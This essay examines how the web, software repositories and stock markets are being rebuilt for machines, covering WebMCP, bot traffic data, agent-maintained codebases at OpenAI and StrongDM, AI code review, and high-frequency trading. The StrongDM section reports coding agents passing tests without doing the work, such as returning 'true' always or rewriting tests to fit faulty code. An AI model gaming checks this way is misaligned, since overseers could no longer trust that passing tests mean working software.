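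The website's owner pays for the new interface, but any savings on tokens go to the user or the AI company that pays for them. The owner therefore needs another reason to build one, such as extra sales or lighter server traffic.

### The main standards and who uses them

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. It gives AI systems a common format for finding and calling the tools an outside service offers. Companies have used it to open up databases, office software and code repositories, and Amazon opened its advertising APIs through MCP in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Each service defines its own tools under the protocol. In an example from Lù and colleagues, fetching a file requires the owner and the repository on one code-hosting service but a project number on another.

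Most websites have not adopted MCP. In *The next steps on the Web and WebMCP*, Nahas says they had no reason to offer an MCP server because they already had a website. He has an interest in this argument because he helped create WebMCP, which puts tools for agents in the web page itself. But his explanation is plausible, since running a separate server means handling logins and shopping carts twice.

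With WebMCP, a page registers each tool with the browser by giving its name, description, input format and the code to run. For a simple form, a developer only needs to add a few labels to the existing code. The agent and the user share one page, one login and one cart, which addresses Lù and colleagues' complaint that APIs don't keep track of what is on the screen. Different sites can still give the same action different names, though Shopify has avoided this among its own shops by giving them all the same tools.

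Google and Microsoft launched WebMCP in August 2025, and it was still a proposal in late 2026. *Intent to Experiment*, the Chromestatus notice that Chrome's developers posted in May 2026, outlined a trial in versions 149 to 156 of the browser and estimated a full release in version 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists a trial in its Edge browser that was due to expire on 17 November. The developers of Firefox and Safari were still discussing their position as of 5 November, according to *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide. ChatGPT's desktop app supported the proposal, but Journal du Net found in October that Anthropic's Claude and Google's own Gemini didn't yet support it natively.

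Websites can adopt WebMCP very quickly when a platform sets it up for them. In August 2026 Shopify added WebMCP tools to every shop that uses its standard page templates, with nothing for merchants to install. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, lets its customers switch WebMCP on with one click. However, nekuda's *🚨 Breaking 🚨 Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP* reports that some of Shopify's tools broke on some pages, and attributes this to Shopify's decision to use the same set everywhere.

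These figures count the shops that offer the tools, not the agents that use them, and there seems to be no public count of purchases made through WebMCP. They also aren't evidence that competition forced shops to rebuild, because a merchant may have an agent interface without knowing it, whereas the owner of a steam-powered factory had to decide to pay for new motors.

Usage figures are better for services aimed at programmers. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agents issue 70% of the data-retrieval commands sent through the API of Stripe, a payments company. At Alpaca, a brokerage firm, agents' share of API calls rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. Both companies supplied their own numbers, and their customers are more likely than ordinary shoppers to use agents. About a quarter of developers now design APIs mainly for agents.

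An older and simpler idea, llms.txt, has done less well. It is an easily written text file that describes a site's pages so that a language model doesn't have to work through their code. A researcher quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* says that many documentation sites now have one, but according to Journal du Net, agents largely ignore them.

### Identity and payment

A website's operator may also need to know whether a visitor is a person or an agent. This is difficult when an agent uses its owner's browser and login, because its requests look like the owner's. WebMCP doesn't identify who called a function by default, but Journal du Net shows how a developer can add a label that records it.

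In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that agents should state their identity, the person they represent and their purpose in every request. Websites would publish their rules for agents in a file called agents.txt. Parts of this are already in use, as Cloudflare sorts some traffic into verified bots and signed agents, but the full scheme is only a proposal. It would depend on agents describing themselves honestly.

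Shopping agents also need a way to pay. Shopify promotes the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that covers a whole purchase. Shopify turns it on by default, and each shop advertises its support at a fixed web address that agents can check. *Bots Surpass Human Internet Traffic for the First Time, Cloudflare CEO Says* (Rahimi, 2026) reports that Cloudflare uses x402, a payment standard built by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, for small charges such as reading a page.

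A payment standard doesn't establish who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov in July 2026 that agents couldn't fully take part in the online economy because neither payments nor liability had been solved. PitchBook estimates that agents handle about 1%, or $200 billion, of the $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them. Forsy, a start-up, estimates that agents produce $36 billion of economic value a year. Both estimates are rough, and they measure different things.

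### How much an agent interface helps

The most direct comparison comes from Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Building the Web for Agents*. They developed VOIX, a system that resembles WebMCP, in which a page declares its tools and any information the agent needs in two new kinds of HTML tag (HTML is the code that web pages are written in). They then timed 11 tasks in three small web applications. An agent using VOIX competed with Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, and with an agent that worked through ordinary pages using BrowserGym, a research tool. Five of the tasks show the range of results, in seconds:

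| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on tasks in progress | 1.30 | 4.43 | 6.90 |
| Delete a selected object | 0.96 | 16.29 | 5.69 |
| Rotate a triangle by 90° | 1.11 | 89.12 | Failed |
| Start the first day of a fitness plan | 1.07 | Failed | 26.27 |
| Create a week's fitness plan | 14.38 | 229.52 | 1,271.00 |

VOIX completed all 11 tasks, while Comet completed 10 and BrowserGym nine. On tasks that another system also completed, VOIX was about three to 88 times as fast. The largest difference was on the week's fitness plan, which took the BrowserGym agent more than 21 minutes because it had to take a long series of steps on the page.

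The speed advantage is so large that it probably isn't due to chance, but the test favoured VOIX. The applications came from a three-day event at which 16 developers built software specifically to use VOIX, and the tools suited the tasks. A user who wanted something the developers hadn't thought of might have found no tool for it. The agents also didn't all run on the same language model, so part of the difference may come from the models. With only 11 tasks, the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance.

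An independent experiment by Yueqi Song and others, cited by Schultze and colleagues, used WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, to compare agents that browsed, agents that used APIs and agents that could do both. Agents that could do both did better than those that only browsed, but the size of the gain depended strongly on how good the APIs were, so a badly designed agent interface may help little.

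Declaring a tool on a web page should raise the agent's performance relative to a person's, because it speeds up the agent and leaves the page unchanged for people. In the electric factory, by contrast, a better layout helped both the worker and the machine. Schultze and colleagues compared agents only with each other, so their test doesn't show whether agents overtook people. Someone who has already selected an object can press the delete key in about a second, which is as fast as VOIX, but would probably need much longer than 14 seconds to put together a week of exercises.

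Schultze and colleagues also warn that tools can become outdated if developers add a button to the page and forget to add the matching tool. At the event, teams learned the system quickly but found it harder to decide which tools were worth having. Tools that copied single clicks were easy to maintain but saved little time, while tools that completed a whole task were faster but failed when a user wanted something slightly different.

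Agents have become more useful on ordinary pages. Clubic's *ChatGPT peut désormais interagir avec vos onglets* describes a browser extension that lets ChatGPT fill in forms, send messages and download files, even for users who don't pay. Journal du Net agrees that models have improved but reports that complex pages with many options remain difficult. Better agents will probably fail less often on such pages, but they may still be slower there than with a tool, which needs one call instead of several rounds of looking and clicking.

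### What Cloudflare's 57% measures

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bot traffic online had exceeded human traffic for the first time. Hello Partner (2026) reported on 8 June that bots were making 57.2% of requests for HTML content.

VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* explains that the measure covers requests for web pages and leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, games and email. Bots are a minority of Cloudflare's traffic when all types of web request are included. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, puts their share at 34.8% in June and 35.5% from July to September. Their share is probably lower on this count because people's browsers also request a page's images and other files, while many bots request only the text.

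Some news reports treated all these bots as AI agents, as SiliconANGLE did in its headline *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026), but the 57% also includes search engines' crawlers, scrapers and other automated visitors. AI bots averaged only 4.2% of page requests in 2025, according to VPNCentral. Prince called the data "a bit messy", and Cloudflare's review of 2025 found that non-AI bots were making more requests than people at the start of that year, which makes it doubtful that June 2026 was the first time bots overtook people.

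Most AI bots aren't carrying out tasks for anyone. From July to September 2026, 47.6% of AI crawling was to collect training data, 38.9% had mixed purposes, and only 3.7% was in response to a user's request. Osmonbekov cites a report by the security firm HUMAN Security, which found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. That traffic must have started from very little, because crawlers collecting training data still made up 67.5% of all AI traffic.

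Cloudflare may also miss some agents, since one that works in its user's own browser can be mistaken for a person. The measured share of bot traffic depends heavily on how Cloudflare classifies requests. On 24 September 2026, bots' share of requests jumped by about two percentage points in the United States, Germany and Singapore simultaneously. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had changed what it counted as a bot.

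Finally, counting requests doesn't measure people's attention. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) points out that people still spend far more time online than these numbers suggest. A researcher at IBM says that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. Bots could therefore make most of the requests for pages while people read as much as before.

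### Sites that block or charge agents

Many website owners are trying to keep machines out. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers unless a site's owner allowed them in, and introduced a system for charging them per page. Bandara and colleagues attribute this largely to the collapse of an arrangement in which search engines read a site's pages and sent it visitors in return. By mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler was reading 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent. TechnologyChecker's figure for July to September 2026 is 988 pages per visitor, still far more than the five or so that Google reads.

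Over the year to that quarter, the share of crawler requests that returned the type of error websites use for refusals rose from 14.4% to 37.3%. This type includes "page not found", so not all of these errors were refusals. But the share of requests that succeeded fell from 73.1% to 46.7%, and missing pages are unlikely to explain so large a change.

Cloudflare sells tools both for letting agents in and for keeping crawlers out, which makes sense because its customers want different things. A shop earns money when an agent buys coffee, but a news site funded by advertising earns nothing when a crawler reads an article. Rynne Whitnah of IBM expects more publishers to respond by putting their work behind paywalls.

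Even a business that wants customers may object to how an agent behaves. PYMNTS's *Muse and Instinct are coming. Is your business ready for personal assistants?* describes a reported dispute at Resy, a restaurant booking service. A user asked an assistant called Instinct to find him a table at a popular restaurant. The assistant checked every ten minutes, then sent a request every 0.4 seconds around the time new tables became available. Resy closed the user's account and cancelled his future reservations.

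At that rate the agent was making 150 requests a minute, more than anyone could make by hand. An agent can beat people to something scarce without a special interface, and if Resy had allowed it, diners without agents would have had a worse chance of getting a table. Bandara and colleagues think agents should have the same right of access as the people they represent, but with limits on how often they make requests. A limit close to human speed would have let the user keep his agent without giving him much of an advantage.

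Google is considering controls in the browser. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) describes an early proposal in which an agent would start with few permissions and ask for more. For instance, a user could let it read a shop's pages but not click or type there. The controls might not distinguish a button that opens the next page from one that deletes something. Tools declared by the website could help, because the website names each one and can note whether it changes anything, but the user would have to trust the website to do this honestly.

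Blocking can also shut people out. One reader of Tom's Hardware, who runs a small message board, wrote that AI crawlers had used tens of gigabytes of data a day and repeatedly knocked it offline. The board is now open only to registered users, so people who used to read it without an account have lost access, even though nobody rebuilt the site for machines.

### Pages for people

Proposals for the future of the web differ in how much they leave for human visitors. In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) imagine agents planning and carrying out tasks such as booking flights, while people still use websites. Lù and colleagues suggest linking the agent's interface to the human one, so that anything an agent does also shows up on the ordinary page, where a user can watch and take over.

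In *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) want developers to build software from small actions that agents can combine. They expect screens for people to often become secondary, used mainly for supervision, finding faults and handling exceptions, though they accept that many systems will have to serve both people and agents. Bandara and colleagues go further and propose a gradual move to publishing for agents first, in a new format, alongside pages for people during the transition.

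None of these papers shows that websites are abandoning their human visitors. Shopify's tools run inside the ordinary shop, and Google says it designed WebMCP mainly for browsing with a person present. But a company that gets most of its orders through agents would have less reason to spend money on the pages people see. The site might then get worse for people who prefer to shop for themselves, even if nobody decided to exclude them.

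Some changes help both people and agents. Browsers produce an accessibility tree, an outline of a page that lists its buttons, links and text boxes by name so that blind people's screen readers can identify them. Many agents read the same outline. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstration shows an agent without declared tools trying to work out a booking form partly from labels written for accessibility. If a button has only a picture of a shopping cart, screen readers and agents that rely on the outline may be unable to tell what it does unless the developer adds a proper label.

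WebMCP is less helpful to someone who uses a screen reader without an agent. Its tools don't label the buttons on the page, so an owner who adds tools but neglects the labels would improve the site only for agents. A blind person who does use an agent, however, might gain more from the tools than a sighted person would. Lù and colleagues warn that blanket rules against bots would apply equally to crawlers and to agents that people rely on as assistive technology.

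## Software written for AI agents to maintain

An online shop can add tools for agents without changing its web pages. It's harder to serve people and agents separately in a program's code, because both read and edit the same files. In February 2026, OpenAI and the security software maker StrongDM described how they had arranged their code files for agents.

Programmers keep a program's files in a repository, which also records every past change. To change the program, a programmer submits a set of proposed edits called a pull request. Traditionally, a colleague reads the edits, comments on them and approves them before anyone merges them into the program. This code review catches mistakes and means that at least two people know what the new code does.

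### OpenAI's repository

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that started with an empty repository in August 2025 and banned itself from writing code. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. The team began with three engineers and grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built the same product by hand for comparison.

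Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to the agents' environment rather than to Codex itself. When an agent failed, the engineers worked out what it lacked and had Codex add it.

The engineers began with the instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md, which many repositories contain and which an agent reads before it starts work. They first put all their guidance into a single large file, but this left less room for the task in the text the agent could process at once, and the rules soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that mainly points to other documents.

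Programmers often make decisions in conversation, but an agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or an engineer's memory. The team therefore moved design decisions, plans and lists of known problems into documents in the repository. Automatic checks confirm that these documents are current and link to one another, and an agent regularly looks for outdated pages and proposes corrections.

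The team also made the program's structure unusually strict. Each part has a fixed series of layers, and code in one layer may depend only on certain others. Linters, programs that inspect code without running it, reject code that breaks these rules. Their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem, because an agent will read them. Lopopolo says most teams would put off such a rigid structure until they had hundreds of engineers.

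Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it through a browser and search its logs. An engineer can therefore ask for the product to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether it does.

Codex wrote the first instruction file and the linters that later runs inherit. Although engineers decided what to build, this is closer to AI systems constructing their own niche than a robot warehouse is.

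Some of these changes would help people too, because a new employee also can't look up a decision that exists only in a colleague's memory. But the volume of code makes it hard for people to keep up. The team merged 3.5 pull requests a day for every engineer, and a million lines across 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. To review everything, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day.

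Codex checks its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve it. People may review a pull request but don't have to. The team lets few checks hold up a merge because it thinks mistakes are easy to correct and waiting wastes too much time. Lopopolo says having so few checks would be irresponsible on a project that produced code more slowly.

Agents also copied bad patterns that were already in the code. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning this up, until they wrote their preferences down as rules and set agents to look for violations. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the program's design will stay coherent over several years.

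### StrongDM's software factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team that McCarthy founded at StrongDM in July 2025. Its rules are "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans." McCarthy adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens has room for improvement.

The team first relied on ordinary tests stored with the code. Agents found ways to pass them without doing the work, for example by writing a function that always returned "true". An agent that can edit both a program and its tests can also rewrite the tests to match a faulty program.

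StrongDM tested its software with scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from beginning to end. The team often kept these outside the repository. A language model judges what share of the attempts would probably satisfy the user. StrongDM's product manages people's access to services such as Slack and Google Drive, so the team had agents build imitations of six such services. Simulated users can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations without reaching a usage limit or breaking anything real.

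OpenAI's agents still read the code during review, while StrongDM judges the program mainly by its behaviour. StrongDM's method resembles hiring outside testers, and scenarios hidden from the coding agents are harder to cheat on than visible tests. But a scenario can reveal only the kind of problem it covers. This seems a serious weakness for security software, because attackers look for behaviour that no ordinary user would trigger. The imitation services used in testing may also differ from the real ones.

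### What outsiders made of them

The programmer Simon Willison visited StrongDM's team in October 2025 and saw the imitation services working. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) calls what he saw a glimpse of one possible future for programming. He writes that security software is the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. He thinks the most important open question is how to prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests. He finds the method much less interesting if it really costs an extra $20,000 a month per engineer, since few products would earn enough to pay for it.

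Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, assessed OpenAI's account for the consultancy Thoughtworks. She liked the mixture of AI checks and fixed rules, but found that the account concentrated on keeping the code tidy and said too little about checking that the product did what it should. Lopopolo does describe agents reproducing bugs and recording videos of the repaired product, but he gives no figures for bugs or failures. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain code.

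Böckeler also doubted that the method would suit older programs, because many are so irregular that a newly installed linter would produce more warnings than anyone could deal with. She expected programmers to choose from fewer languages and designs in future, partly according to how well agents handle them.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules invert how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. If a fault let an intruder into a customer's systems, no programmer would have read and approved the code that caused it. The article calls StrongDM's approach a "dark factory", a term it borrows from Dan Shapiro, who ranks AI-assisted programming in five levels.

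### Do instruction files and tidy code help agents?

More than 60,000 public repositories contain instruction files for agents, but the evidence that the files improve results is weak. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four programming agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less familiar ones. The agents attempted the tasks with no instruction file and with an AI-generated one. In the less familiar projects, they also attempted them with a file written by the developers.

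The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Generated files lowered it slightly, which could also be due to chance, and made tasks 20 to 23% more expensive. The agents followed the instructions in the files. For example, they used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which cost money without solving many more tasks. Overviews of the repository, which AI companies recommend, didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner.

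*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness from context files in three Python repositories, although its test could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the files reduced unnecessary test runs.

These results don't refute Lopopolo, whose team used a short instruction file alongside linters, tests and searchable logs. The experiments also measured success on single tasks, whereas some of OpenAI's rules were meant to keep a program coherent over months. But nobody seems to have run the same project with and without OpenAI's whole arrangement, so the evidence that it helps is the company's own account. The popularity of instruction files isn't good evidence either, because they take almost no effort to add.

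Code that is easy for people to read may also suit AI. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had language models reorganise 5,000 short Python programs without changing what they did. The models were 15 to 30% less likely to break a program if it scored well on CodeHealth, a measure of how easily people can understand code. However, some of the researchers work for CodeScene, which developed the measure, and the programs were competition entries of 60 to 120 lines, far simpler than most commercial software. If the result holds more widely, the changes a company makes to prepare its code for agents could also make it better for people.

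### Twice as many pull requests

The best evidence on what happens to review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

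AI probably didn't cause all of that. He and colleagues' main estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone at the company, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

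The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

These figures are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since developers would probably have had to undo more changes if a lot of obviously broken code had been merged. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of review, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would keep the merge rate high. The revert rate doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed, faults that developers repair with new code, or code that works but will be hard to change later.

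He and colleagues also estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and pull requests of all kinds by 1.8, but they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was more likely to submit a fix in the same repository, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by about as much. This is mildly reassuring, though this measure would miss a fault that a colleague repaired or that came to light a month later.

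Review itself changed a great deal. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company used AI to cover much of the difference:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

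People were still doing more reviewing than before. If these shares apply to the same periods as the totals, the number of pull requests on which a reviewer commented rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and the records don't show how carefully the reviewers read them.

Output also rose more in newer repositories. Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits Böckeler's doubts about older programs, although the newer repositories also use more modern technology.

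Human review is also patchy elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public repositories, though somebody may have read them without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones than for others, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" had a much lower review rate, below 30%. Their rate was about 50% in early 2024, before programming agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

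### How good AI reviewers are

The effect of people reviewing less depends partly on how much AI reviewers catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to public software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, at about $3 per review. The best model available five months earlier identified 47.7%.

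The same agents did up to 25.5% worse on two large private repositories. Fewer of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines alone, so a reviewer had to know more about the rest of the program. This suggests that documentation of the kind OpenAI moved into its repository could help reviewers, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that directly.

They report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. Half the bugs in the test were ones that reviewers had caught before merging and half were ones they had missed, so the 50% almost entirely reflects how the bugs were chosen and isn't a fair measure of human skill. The combined figure also assumes that people keep reviewing as carefully as before, which is doubtful at a company where more of them approve changes without comment.

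Agents were better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. A company that relies on AI review might therefore see few serious failures at first while its code gradually becomes harder to work with. The merge and revert rates in the study by He and colleagues would not measure that decline.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

People who review agent-written code first have to understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students worked on a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that offered only general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their programs and extended them without the agent. The study concludes that agents make programmers more productive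 but harm their understanding. Novices with an agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so a working program is poor evidence that its author understands it.

In interviews for *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), all 33 participants said they generally understood AI-written code less well than their own. On the study's small tasks, however, about half rated their understanding of both the same, and the average rating was only slightly lower for AI-written code. Some participants expected the gap to grow with larger tasks.

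Programmers also may not try to understand the code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports that students using agents on a project read a median of 30% of the generated code before adding it to the repository. One student blamed the deadline and "the stress of the 100 thousand lines". Professionals may be more careful, but they can face similar pressure when their employer doubles its target.

The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* understood more when the agent wrote simpler code, so companies could ask agents for code that people find easy to read. By contrast, Lopopolo says the OpenAI team's code doesn't always match people's stylistic preferences, which he considers acceptable as long as the code is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents.

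## Stock markets rebuilt for trading algorithms

Programmers can read an AI agent's code before it runs if they make the time, but trading software may send a stock exchange thousands of orders in a few seconds, too many for traders to check each one. As recently as the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial transactions. Markets for shares, futures, currencies and government bonds are now almost entirely electronic, so they show what happens when rebuilding for machines is nearly complete.

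### From trading floors to computer rooms

On a trading floor, brokers agreed prices face to face. An electronic exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the prices people and firms are offering to buy or sell it at. If the best offer to buy a share is £10.00 and the best offer to sell is £10.01, an investor who wants the share immediately pays £10.01. The spread is the difference between the two prices, in this case a penny. Some firms try to earn the spread by keeping offers open on both sides. Traders call this providing liquidity, because it lets investors trade immediately.

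If two firms offer the same price, the exchange serves the one whose order arrived first. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, point out that exchanges used versions of this rule when people did the trading. But a computer applies it far more literally than people could, processing messages one at a time however close together they arrive, so a lead too small for a person to notice can decide who gets the trade.

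Trading firms rebuilt their surroundings to trade faster than their rivals. They paid exchanges for direct feeds of price data and for space beside the exchanges' computers (co-location). They bought property next to exchanges and on their rooftops, and moved trading algorithms from ordinary software onto specialised hardware. They also set up microwave links between cities, because signals travel about 50% faster through air than through glass fibre, which saves more than 1.5 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) over a distance of 1,000 kilometres. Firms commonly measured the speed race in milliseconds around 2011, but by 2021 they were measuring it in microseconds (millionths) and even nanoseconds (billionths).

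### How a race works

Many races between trading firms start with a price change in Chicago, where traders buy and sell futures contracts based on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Funds that track the same index trade on other exchanges. If the futures price jumps, offers to sell the funds at the old price become too cheap. In latency arbitrage, or "sniping", other firms try to buy at the old price before the firms that made those offers can cancel them.

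Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed races to trade first on the design of exchanges. Traders usually profit by knowing something others don't, but in these races someone can profit even when everyone sees the same price change at the same moment, because the exchange has to process one message first.

Suppose N equally fast firms are watching, and one of them has made the offer that is now out of date. Its message to cancel competes with N − 1 messages to buy. It has a 1/N chance of coming first, so with five firms it loses 80% of the time. Firms expect these losses and charge a wider spread to cover them, so investors who never take part in a race help to pay for it.

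A person who had made the offer would lose the race every time. A typical race is won by 10 microseconds or less, and people need about a fifth of a second, at least 20,000 times as long, just to press a button when a light comes on.

People in trading firms therefore work before and after the trades. They design strategies, write and install the software, limit how much it can risk, and watch the positions it builds. Aquilina and colleagues list skilled staff as perhaps firms' most important need in the speed race, ahead of cables and microwave links.

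### What the races cost investors

Ordinary market data leaves out failed attempts to trade, so researchers can't see who lost a race to trade. Aquilina and colleagues used a British regulator's legal powers to obtain every message exchanged between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning shares in 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including the messages telling firms that they had been too late.

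Each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had an average of 537 races per day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

Races made up about 22% of FTSE 100 trading by value, or 44% under a looser definition that counted messages up to three milliseconds apart. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But with 537 races a day for each of 100 companies, the total was more than £100,000 a day.

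Aquilina and colleagues express the cost as a tax on trading. They divide the profits from races by the value of all trading outside races and get 0.53 basis points, or about 53 pence on every £10,000. Investors were paying a little over 3 basis points in spreads, so eliminating latency arbitrage could have cut that cost by about 17%.

The researchers also estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide. This estimate is less certain than the British figures because it assumes that other markets resemble London's. The London data is strong evidence that the races were common and expensive in 2015, but firms have had more than a decade to change their methods.

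Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses. They did about 80% of the buying and selling at out-of-date prices but had made only 42% of the offers accepted in those trades. In effect, the races moved money from the rest of the market to a few fast firms.

Slower firms haven't disappeared, though. Firms outside the top six made the other 58% of those offers. Aquilina and colleagues show that, in theory, a slow firm can lose every race over its own offers and still break even, because the spread that fast firms charge is just wide enough. The pressure to copy the fastest firms is therefore strong for anyone who wants to win races and weaker for others, such as someone buying shares to hold until retirement, who doesn't need a microwave link.

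### Cheaper trading

Electronic markets have also saved investors money. Aquilina and colleagues accept that replacing human dealing clearly reduced the cost of trading, and cite several studies that measured the reduction. But most of it came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. This suggests that investors could have had most of the savings without the later speed race, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

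*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) cites research linking high-frequency trading to narrower spreads, faster trades and prices that reflect information more efficiently. It also cites concerns that high-frequency traders may stop providing liquidity when prices are volatile, which is when other investors may need it most.

These findings are compatible because investors can be better off than they were with trading floors and still pay more than they would in an electronic market without races.

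### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, one of its largest drops within a day, then recovered rapidly. Some shares lost almost all their value, while others rose more than a thousandfold. Braun and colleagues say the shock appeared too quickly for people to intervene. Exchanges cancelled some of the trades later that day.

The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash. Their staffs published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* on 30 September 2010, nearly five months after the crash. Researchers still disagree about what causes flash crashes in general. They have suggested large orders, typing mistakes, manipulation, a shortage of offers on one side of the market, and algorithms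 reacting to one another.

Regulators began adding a safeguard before they had settled the cause of the May 6 flash crash. The SEC's chairman told Congress that month that the agency was working with exchanges on circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share if its price moves too far. According to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, the first version applied when a share's price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

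The exchange's computer has to trigger a circuit breaker because a person would be too slow. But the halt restores some of the time for human judgement that faster trading took away, so people can look for news that explains the price, withdraw mistaken orders and decide whether to trade at the new level.

### Smaller crashes

Circuit breakers of this kind miss much smaller jumps, which are far more common. Johnson and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 such jumps, according to Braun and colleagues. A jump counted if a share's price moved at least 0.8% in one direction, over at least ten trades, within 1.5 seconds. Johnson and colleagues argued that the market had entered an "all-machine phase", in which algorithms triggered one another too quickly for people to step in.

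Braun and colleagues tested this explanation using 2007 and 2008 data on S&P 500 companies, and found 5,529 such jumps. Only algorithms could place enough small orders to cause a jump within milliseconds. But in about 60% of cases, a single order, which a person could have placed, moved the price by at least 0.5%. In 40 to 45%, one order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold.

Gaps in the order book also matter. Goldman Sachs's shares had 124 of these jumps in 2008, compared with nine for Apple's. Apple's order book had offers at nearly every price, while Goldman's had many gaps, so a large order for Goldman's shares would use up the nearest offers and then be filled at a much worse price.

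This is good evidence against blaming every jump on feedback between algorithms. It doesn't rule feedback out, because an algorithm can also place a large order, and the data are timed only to the nearest second. The dispute is about what starts a jump, but even if a person placed the first order, other people would have very little time to react.

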